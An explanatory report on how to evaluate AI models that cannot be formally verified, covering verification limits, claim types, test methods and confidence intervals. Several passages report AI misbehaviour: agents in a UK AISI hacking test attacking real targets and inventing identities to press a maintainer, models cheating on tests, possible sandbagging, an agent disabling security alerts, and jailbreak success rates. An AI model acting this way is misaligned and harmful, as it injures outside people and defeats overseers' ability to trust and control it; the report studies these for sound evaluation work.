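# Choosing how to evaluate an AI model that cannot be formally verified

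## What does it mean that a model cannot be verified?

Evaluating an AI model means finding out whether it does a job well and safely enough for people to rely on it. Engineers can prove this mathematically for some ordinary software, but nobody can for most AI models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the clearest example. They produce text piece by piece, passing everything written so far through billions of numbers set during training, and no one knows how to prove that the text will be right. So a hospital that wants to use such a model, or a developer who wants to release one, has to decide from tests. Tests cost money and cover only some of the cases the model will meet, so it is worth asking how much confidence each further expense adds.

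### Verification, validation and evaluation

Suppose a clinic runs two programs. One sorts the waiting list by arrival time, and the other is a language model that answers patients' medical questions.

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input the property covers. For the sorting program, the property is simply that the output contains exactly the entries of the input, in order of arrival. The proof is short if the program works by inserting entries one at a time into a list that is already in order. An empty list is in order, and putting one more entry in its right place keeps the list in order and loses no entries. The program therefore sorts lists of every length correctly, including lists that nobody will ever enter.

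*Validation* means showing that a system meets the need it was built for, not just its written specification. If the nurses need the list sorted by urgency, the proof may still hold, but the program is no use to them. In a draft technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, organisations likewise verify a system against written specifications and validate it against users' needs, whether or not anyone has stated them.

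*Evaluation* is a looser term for any planned test or observation that serves as evidence about a model's abilities or behaviour. The clinic might put 500 patient questions to the model and have a doctor mark the answers. The results can be very good evidence, but they don't prove anything about how the model will answer a question that wasn't in the test.

### What a proof needs

Proving that a system has some property requires a precise statement of the property, a mathematical model of the system that is small enough to reason about, and a correct model of the surroundings the system will work in. Some neural networks meet all three requirements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-standing test problem called ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft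 to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers about the state of the aircraft and has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). An engineer can specify a range for each of the five inputs and the advice that the network must or must not give within those ranges.

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) calls the two halves of such a property the precondition and the postcondition. One common method turns the network's arithmetic into a set of constraints, adds the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition, and runs a solver on them. If the solver finds numbers that satisfy all the constraints, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds for every input in the range. The proof applies to real aircraft only to the extent that the five numbers describe the real encounter,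 so it doesn't cover an aircraft with a faulty sensor.

For the medical model, the property would have to be something like "gives no harmful advice". That is not a condition on strings of text, because the same sentence about the usual dose of a painkiller can be fine for one patient and dangerous for another whose kidneys are failing. Dolcetti and colleagues note that with generated content it is harder even to identify the properties worth proving, let alone formalise them. One can substitute a narrower property, for instance that small changes to the question leave the answer much the same, but a model with that property can still give wrong answers.

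The model's surroundings are no easier to verify. They include patients who leave out some of their symptoms and whatever software the clinic has connected to the model. Dolcetti and colleagues criticize most verification work for treating the model alone, because a system is only as strong as its weakest component. Their example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which creates new points of attack in the interactions between components.

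That leaves the tractable model of the system. A language model with fixed parameters is a definite mathematical function that accepts inputs of limited length, so in principle one could try every input. But GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which allows around 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts of just ten tokens, too many to test. "Cannot be verified" describes the limits of present methods and of what anyone has managed to specify, rather than a proven impossibility.

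### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifiers avoid trying inputs one by one, but verifying even basic properties of neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, the tools that scale to large networks are therefore sound but incomplete. They enclose all the outputs that the network could produce in a larger, simpler shape. If that shape contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce them.

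The networks in the 2026 competition have from about 100 to 138 million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. The largest network is VGGNet-16, an older image classifier, for which the tools must determine whether changing some pixels, from one to all 150,528, can change the label. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample, but the people who proposed the problems often cut them to fit the tools. For the benchmark on transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, they shrank two image classifiers to two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The shrunken networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the tools must determine whether a change of 1/255 in the value of each pixel can change the label.

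Verification work on language models has reached GPT-2, with heavy qualifications. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the version with 124 million parameters and shifted the numbers that represent each word of the prompt by 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. They could certify that the model's next token would stay the same for 45 of 50 prompts when considering only the twenty most likely candidates, and for 20 of 50 when considering the whole vocabulary. These shifts are too small to cover any actual change of wording. The calculation also relies on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then doubled, so the proof depends partly on testing. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a short symbolic program and proves properties of the result over a fixed list of 1,280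 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

Verifiers are software, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Many verification methods also reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, calls conclusions that ignore this difference irrelevant. That seems too harsh for a property with a wide margin, but it is a fair objection near the boundary, and the competition organisers had to rewrite their rules this year to deal with such cases.

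### What can still be checked exactly

Even when a model cannot be verified, the ordinary programs around it usually can be. Suppose the clinic's model reaches the patient records only through a small program that passes on requests to read and blocks everything else. An engineer can prove that no output of the model will alter a record through that program. The proof covers any text the model could produce, so it holds regardless of the number of parameters. It does not cover any other route the model might have to the records.

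Other exact checks apply to one output at a time:

- A format checker confirms that a reply has the required fields, and that the dose is a number within a permitted range.
- Unit tests run a piece of code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For code that a model has written they are exact about those inputs and settle nothing about others.
- If the model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small checking program goes through every step by fixed rules. It makes no difference whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof.

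None of these verifies the model, and its next answer may fail. But the user learns whether each answer fails before relying on it, which is enough for many purposes.

A small verified network can also check the inputs to a large unverified one. The competition includes classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that screen what people type to a chatbot, one of them for medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence and a set of its rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box containing them. The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings that land outside the box, or the language model that produces the points.

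Dolcetti and colleagues want far more verification, extended to training data and to the connections between components. They argue partly that verification takes many resources but need not be repeated until the model changes, whereas each test case reveals little about any other case. A more ambitious proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI system safe relative to both.

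Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, since somebody must now show that the model of the world matches the world. He says errors can enter at every step from the properties people care about to a written specification, then to the running system, and then to reality. His example is a proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Biologists cannot yet tell which DNA is safe, so nobody could write the specification. Simple specifications can also be wrong. If the engineer at the clinic requires the output to be in order but forgets to require that it contain the same entries, a program that always returns an empty list will provably meet the specification. Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem if someone made a mistake translating the theorem into Lean. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the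 Edge of Comprehension*, make the general point that formal tools still depend on people to check that their inputs are well specified.

The objection is much weaker against "this program never passes on a write request" than against "this DNA is harmless", because the formal specification of the first is short enough for a second engineer to read and dispute. It makes sense to prove the narrow statements wherever they matter and spend the testing budget on the rest. Hatfield-Dodds, who wants formal methods used alongside other methods, would probably not disagree.

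### From tested cases to untested ones

The clinic's only evidence about the quality of the model's medical advice is therefore its 500 marked answers. Even if 480 were right, the model could logically still get every other question wrong. Extending the result to other questions requires an assumption about how the clinic chose the 500 questions.

The *target population* is the full set of cases, users and conditions to which a claim applies. Here it might be every question that the clinic's adult patients will send next year, including misspelled ones. If the clinic drew its 500 questions at random from that population, a model that often fails would very probably have failed often in the sample too, and sample-size formulas give the probability. This inference doesn't hold if the questions came from a medical examination, because examination questions are tidy and supply the facts needed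 to answer them. Nobody can sample next year's questions, so the clinic has to use last year's and assume that patients will keep asking similar ones. Test questions may also have leaked. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points to benchmark items that had ended up in a model's training data, and correct answers to such items may be recall.

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask that anyone who reports a result state its assumptions, and that test cases correspond to something real in the system's use. They remark that a change in the weather means more for a self-driving car than a change in image contrast.

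A single dangerous answer refutes the claim that the model never gives one, however the tester found it. But when a search finds no error, we know only that the answer survived scrutiny, as Marro and colleagues put it.

A score also depends on the test set-up. The *harness* is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, prompts, memory and limits. If the clinic tests the model with a drug database and then deploys it without one, the 480 was achieved by a different system. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. A tired doctor may approve advice that a rested one would have rejected. Such mistakes, or an unlucky sample of questions, can lead to a *false pass*, where the evaluation accepts a model that does not meet the requirement, or a *false alarm*, where it rejects one that does. A false pass may injure a patient,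 while a false alarm leaves the clinic without a useful tool. Raising the pass mark makes false passes less likely but false alarms more likely. To reduce both, the clinic needs more or better evidence.

### Two meanings of confidence

Suppose the clinic draws 59 questions at random and finds no dangerous answer. A statistician may report "with 95 per cent confidence" that the model answers dangerously less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent describes the method, which would give a false bound at most about one time in twenty if it were used repeatedly on fresh samples. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the probability of finding no dangerous answer in 59 questions would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.048, and at higher rates it would be lower still.

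This differs from a 95 per cent probability that *this* model is below the limit, which would be a degree of belief and would depend on what one thought before the test. Suppose, for simplicity, that every model on the market gives dangerous answers either 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the time, and that two buyers see the same 59 clean answers and get the same report from the statistician. A buyer who started out thinking that nine in ten models are the worse kind should still put the chance of having one at about 32 per cent. A buyer who started out thinking that only one in ten are should put it below 1 per cent.

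A decision to deploy depends on belief, as does a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That belief must account for doubts that the statistical figure leaves out. If the clinic learns that its doctor skimmed the last forty answers, it should believe the result much less, even though the formula still gives 95 per cent.

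## Which kind of test fits which claim?

The clinic only needs to decide whether its model may answer adult patients without a nurse reading each reply first. Even a carefully run test is a waste of money if no result could change that decision.

### From a decision to a claim

A *claim* is the statement that a test should support. "The model gives good medical advice" is too vague to be one, because two doctors could read the same 500 answers and disagree about whether they bear it out. A usable claim names five things, which for the clinic might be:

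- The task: answer written medical questions, or pass them on to a nurse.
- The target population: next year's questions from the clinic's adult patients.
- The conditions: this version of the model, with the clinic's prompt and drug database, and nobody reading the replies first.
- The threshold: at most 1 reply in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that two doctors independently judge that a patient who followed it could come to serious harm.
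- The cost of each mistake: injured patients for a false pass, and for a false alarm the hours that nurses spend on questions the model could have handled.

The threshold has to be stricter when mistakes do more harm. If the model only sorted questions into inboxes, a mistake would waste a few minutes, and the clinic could accept a mistake on one question in fifty.

The clinic should write the threshold down before it sees any results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without such a number, people who want to release a model can find almost any score acceptable.

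One threshold is rarely enough, because a model that sends every patient to a nurse never gives a dangerous answer but is useless. Anthropic's guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, therefore asks them to define a pass and a fail precisely and to count both harm and needless refusals. The clinic could also require the model itself to answer at least 70 per cent of the questions that a nurse would have answered alone.

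The test conditions also determine which system the claim is about. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters screened every prompt when outsiders tested Claude Fable 5. Some prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering never reached the model, because the system either refused them or had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. The scores describe the product, which is what a buyer wants to know about, but they may understate what Fable 5 could do without the filters.

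### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about a model are of one of these kinds:

- *Ability*: the model can do X.
- *Tendency*: the model tends to do X when nobody has asked for it.
- *Failure rate*: the model fails at most this often in use.
- *Resistance*: the model's safeguards withstand this much effort to get round them.
- *Comparison*: the model is better than another one at a stated task.

Evidence for one kind of claim can be worthless for another. A model that can write a convincing lie may almost never do so. A model that fails only one ordinary patient in 10,000 may fail within an hour when someone is trying to break it. The better of two models may still be unfit for the job.

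Claims about a model's capabilities and claims about its propensities also lead to different decisions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that developers who find a strong ability in hacking or biology might make the model decline certain requests from the public, whereas developers who find that a model lies might disclose it or postpone the release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also separates the two, defining a safety evaluation as a measurement of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to specific capabilities.

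Developers often make broader claims than any one test could support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intend) is low. The first claim concerns ability and the second combines a tendency with its consequences, so each needs an argument that draws on several kinds of evidence.

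### Why an ability is easier to prove than its absence

One success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, provided the tester rules out a leaked answer, a hint from a person and a grading mistake. To show that the model *can't* solve it, the tester would have to show that it fails with every prompt, harness and *inference budget* (the computation, tokens, time or money that the model may use on one task).

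Failed attempts can be due to chance. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts at some task, ten attempts will all fail about 82 per cent of the time, and a hundred about 13 per cent. The tester also needs many versions of the task, since the model may fail at one and manage another.

More attempts don't help if the set-up prevents success. A model that needs a calculator and doesn't have one may fail a thousand times, then succeed when a user supplies one. Evaluators therefore need *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, which may involve better prompts, better tools, a larger budget or extra training. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers at least show that their harness does as well as an established public one. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*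 reports that Anthropic also worries that a model might deliberately underperform, in which case repeating the same test may not help.

Strong elicitation takes a lot of work, so the LessWrong post allows developers to use easier tests or weaker elicitation as long as they are doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This is sensible if abilities grow gradually enough for the weaker evaluation to give warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so the developer needs a safety margin.

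How much a single success matters depends on who needs it. An attacker who can recognise a working result may need only one success in a hundred attempts, but the clinic would reject a model that was right that rarely. Similarly, when testing tendencies or safeguards, it takes far more evidence to show that lies or successful attacks are rare than to show that they happen.

### Fixed question sets

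The simplest test is a fixed list of prompts with rules for marking the replies. Because every model gets the same list, this kind of test suits comparing models and checking that an old fault has not returned. *How we measure alignment* explains that when OpenAI finds a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of cases around that failure and tracks the results across later models.

A fixed set of questions can support a claim about the failure rate only if it represents the target population. Anthropic's guide for its customers, *Create strong empirical evaluations*, recommends mirroring the real distribution of tasks and including edge cases. These recommendations can conflict. Suppose the clinic tests 400 ordinary questions and 100 unusual ones, and the model fails 1 per cent of the ordinary questions and 20 per cent of the unusual ones. The raw failure rate is 4.8 per cent. If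 only 2 per cent of real questions are unusual, the rate in use would be about 1.4 per cent. The clinic should include unusual questions and weight the results by how often each kind occurs in use.

The form of the questions matters too. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) shows that naming the capital of Laos is much harder than picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, although both questions test geography. She makes the same point about biology tests, where a model that spots errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol may be no help to a person whose experiment has just failed.

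The proportion of refusals isn't a good measure of safety either. Anthropic's November paper gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to help people in a crisis. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,010 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, addresses part of the problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. It scores each model separately for risky content and needless refusals.

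The same paper objects to single prompts mainly because people extract harmful information gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be looking for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends testing entire conversations and failing the model if it replies inappropriately at any point.

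The example shows that a single-prompt test can miss this kind of failure, but not how often that happens. Part of the difference between the two scores arises because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. A model with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing at every turn would fail 9.6 per cent of ten-turn conversations under Anthropic's rule, even if it got no worse as the conversation went on. A tester who wants to know whether gradual pressure weakens the model should compare the failure rate at the first turn with the rate at later turns.

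Most of the cost of a fixed question set comes from writing the questions and getting experts to agree on the answers. After that, the set can be rerun at little cost until the questions leak or become too easy.

### Agent tasks with many steps

An *agent* is a model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or searching the web. To test one, evaluators give it a goal, some tools and a contained place to work, then inspect what it produced and how. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Those evaluations would miss an agent that goes wrong at step forty of a task. Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that lets it act.

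Agent tasks give good evidence of ability, because a long task that ends in a working program is hard to complete by guessing. They can also reveal tendencies, if the evaluators look at how the agent got its result. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for Grok.

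The security company Gray Swan (2026) measures something similar in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time there. Both figures may be correct, because the tests use different tasks and a cheating rate is meaningful only for a specified set of tasks. Rankings also depend on what is tested. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for not cheating, while two of Google's did best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

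A test of ability can also reveal a tendency that nobody was looking for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was comparing two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking skill. Agents had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. The evaluators had left the agents with access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability.

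In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of the actions, in nine of their 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

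The incident shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way without instructions to deceive anyone. The rate of nine out of 43, or 21 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model does so, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. UK AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

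Agent tests are expensive because someone has to build a working environment, pay for long runs and read the records afterwards. The incident means testers also have to pay for containment. UK AISI is now tightening controls on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

### Red teaming

*Red teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The clinic might pay two doctors to spend a week trying to get dangerous advice out of its model. Red teaming suits claims about resistance, which should state how much effort the safeguards withstood and what kind. In Gray Swan's figures on hidden instructions, for example, attackers who had 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent.

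Effort can also be measured in money. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI compared how well the safeguards of four leading models resisted requests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other harmful activities (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It ran 1,500 attacks on each model, all built from publicly documented techniques. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and experts guided the other 500. An attack counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five domains.

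| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

This is strong evidence for comparing the four models, because all of them faced the same method and the gap is at least fiftyfold even for Gemini. It is weaker evidence of how well a model resists attack, because the $14,200 is the cost of a search that found nothing, and an attacker with a new technique might succeed for less. An attack that worked on 70 per cent of requests would not have counted, though many attackers would be satisfied with it. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the results and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

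A count of successful attacks also leaves out how much each one matters. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for rating attacks on safeguards against hacking. The system gives the most weight to what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, and an attack that adds nothing scores zero on that scale.

Red teams can look for bad tendencies as well as weak safeguards. OpenAI gives what it calls auditor agents a lot of computation to vary tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. Because the agents look for failures, their success rate does not estimate how often the model fails in use. When they expose a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company builds a new test to compare models. The main expense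 of red teaming is skilled labour, or the computation that replaces it, and the work has no natural stopping point.

### Simulation

Researchers can simulate situations that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the original evaluation, built after the July incident so that the model could attack without reaching anyone. Mythos 5 frequently attacked there too, often reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The simulation provides much better evidence of a tendency than the original runs, because the researchers could repeat and vary the situation.

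A simulation can also start from ordinary use. OpenAI takes users' conversations with its models, removes identifying details and has several models continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. This allows a fair comparison of the models on realistic work, and it can support a claim about the failure rate if the conversations are representative of future ones. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for its multi-turn tests, in which one model plays the user and responds to the other.

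The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The clinic could have a second model play its patients, but these simulated patients may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened people would, making the medical model look better than it is. Inconsistent tool responses can also reveal to a model that the setting is artificial, which may change its behaviour. Simulated runs are easy to repeat, but the environment takes a lot of work to build and keep realistic, and someone has to check its predictions against real use.

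### Controlled trials with human users

Many decisions depend on what people can do with a model's help. Researchers can measure this in a *randomised controlled trial*, where they assign participants by chance to work with or without the model. With enough participants, random assignment should make the two groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

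*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run to see whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 people could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. For eight weeks everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors judged success without knowing who had used a model.

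Only five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks. These are too few successes to rule out that the models helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

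Other results hint at a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the model group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62.

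Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so those scores might have led readers to expect a much larger effect than the trial found. The effect was smaller partly because users had difficulty getting accurate answers to some kinds of question. The trial therefore measured novices and models together, which makes it a suitable test of what novices can do with the models, but not of what an expert could do with them.

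A trial like this is slow and takes a lot of work. With full attendance, 39 four-hour sessions for 153 people add up to almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and they can't show how much the stronger models released since would help a novice.

Asking people how much a model helped takes less effort than running a controlled trial, but it doesn't show whether their answers are right. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scenarios, and 13 of the 16 participants in one and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. They may be right, but nobody can observe the same team working without the model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while those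 who had models became less convinced that theirs did.

### Examination of model internals

Evaluators with access to a model's parameters can record the numbers inside it as it runs and look for patterns that correspond to, for example, an intention to deceive. This approach, called *interpretability*, is most useful for testing claims about a model's tendencies and for judging how much to trust another test.

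cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools went through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 whether some internal state had influenced what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice. For the state of treating the situation as a test, 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

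cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, evaluators would have to change the internal state, run the same case again and compare. Anthropic's November paper draws the general distinction between tests that observe behaviour and tests of whether an intervention has changed it.

The method misleads when researchers mislabel a pattern, and their tools may miss a pattern that is present. It also requires specialists and a level of access that a customer such as the clinic will rarely have, so the clinic would have to rely on the developer's account.

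### Limited release with observation

Monitoring a model in real use gives the most direct evidence of how it fails there. For the first month, the clinic could have a nurse read every reply before it goes out. It could then let the model answer a tenth of the patients unaided while doctors check a random sample of the replies. Questions from real patients will expose some failures that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, OpenAI reports that a user told one of its agents not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as also covering monitoring notifications.

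OpenAI also compared tests with real use. Models that often reason about what an evaluation is testing for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. So a test can be good evidence that one model is better than another even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

Observing a model in use reveals only the failures that people or their software notice, and a filter that blocks bad actions also hides what the model would have done next. The first users may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI's staff, for example, use its models for research, and patients who volunteer for a clinic's chatbot trial may be younger than its other patients. If the clinic later opens the service to everyone, the early results may no longer apply.

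Testing with real patients takes staff time, and rare failures can take months to appear. More seriously, patients bear the consequences of any failure that isn't caught. The clinic should therefore decide beforehand what would make it stop the test, and first use the other tests to find the failures that can be found without involving patients.

### Choosing a test

The table lists where to start for each claim, with a separate row for the claim that an ability is absent.

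| Claim | Start with | Add | Weak evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Agent tasks, or open questions if X needs only an answer; one verified success is enough | A controlled trial, if the claim is about what people can do with its help | A high multiple-choice score |
| The model can't do X | Many versions of the task, with strong elicitation and a large inference budget | Examination of internals, for signs that the model is holding back | A few failed attempts |
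| The model tends to do X | Agent tasks or simulations that leave room for X without asking for it | Limited release; examination of internals | One striking case from a red team |
| The model fails at most this often in use | A random sample of real cases | Simulation from recorded conversations, then limited release | Examination questions; a red team's success rate |
| Its safeguards withstand this much effort | Red teaming with a stated budget | Paired harmful and harmless prompts, to count needless refusals | Few failures among ordinary users |
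| It is better than another model | The same questions or tasks for both, under the same conditions | Limited release of both, with users assigned at random | Scores from different harnesses |

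## How many test cases does an ordinary success rate need?

Suppose the clinic draws a random sample from last year's questions and has to decide how many answers to pay doctors to mark. The number depends on how far the model's score on a sample is likely to be from the score it would get on the whole target population.

The mathematics is old, but people testing language models have often ignored it. Much of the current practice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, so textbook formulas give the likely error of the score.

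### The standard error

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the model's average score is its true success rate, p. A right answer is 1 − p away from this average and occurs with probability p, while a wrong one is p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of one answer's score, which is its average squared distance from p, is therefore p(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)p<sup>2</sup>, which simplifies to p(1 − p).

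The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of right answers among n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n<sup>2</sup>, leaving p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the *standard error*, which measures how far the score typically falls from p.

In a large sample, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95 per cent of the time. If a model solves 70 per cent of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 70 plus or minus 4 points, or 66 to 74 per cent.

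Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The margin falls from 4 points with 500 tasks to 2 points with 2,000 and 1 point with 8,000. This gets expensive when experts have to write the answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. At the same price per contract, halving the margin would cost another $6 million.

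The formula can be rearranged to estimate how many cases a test needs. A margin of h requires about 1.96<sup>2</sup> × p(1 − p)/h<sup>2</sup> cases, where p is a guess at the success rate. For a margin of 3 points, that is about 900 cases if the model will score around 70 per cent, and 1,070 in the worst case, a score of 50 per cent. A wider margin is often good enough. With 100 tasks, the margin at 70 per cent is 9 points, which is narrow enough to show that the model meets a buyer's requirement of 50 per cent.

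### When the simple interval fails

The simple interval uses the observed score in place of p and assumes that the possible scores follow a bell curve. Both shortcuts work badly when the sample is small or the score is close to 0 or 100 per cent. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the simple interval runs from 85 to 105 per cent. If it gets all 20 right, the interval shrinks to a single point, as though 20 questions had proved the model perfect. (A test with no observed failures needs its own treatment, which the next section gives.)

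The *Wilson interval* fixes most of this. It contains every value of p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that value of p rather than from the observed score. For a score of 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 76 to 99 per cent.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a value of p only if, were p to have that value, a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5 per cent. For 19 successes out of 20, it runs from 75 to 99.9 per cent. It contains the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is, but is usually wider than necessary.

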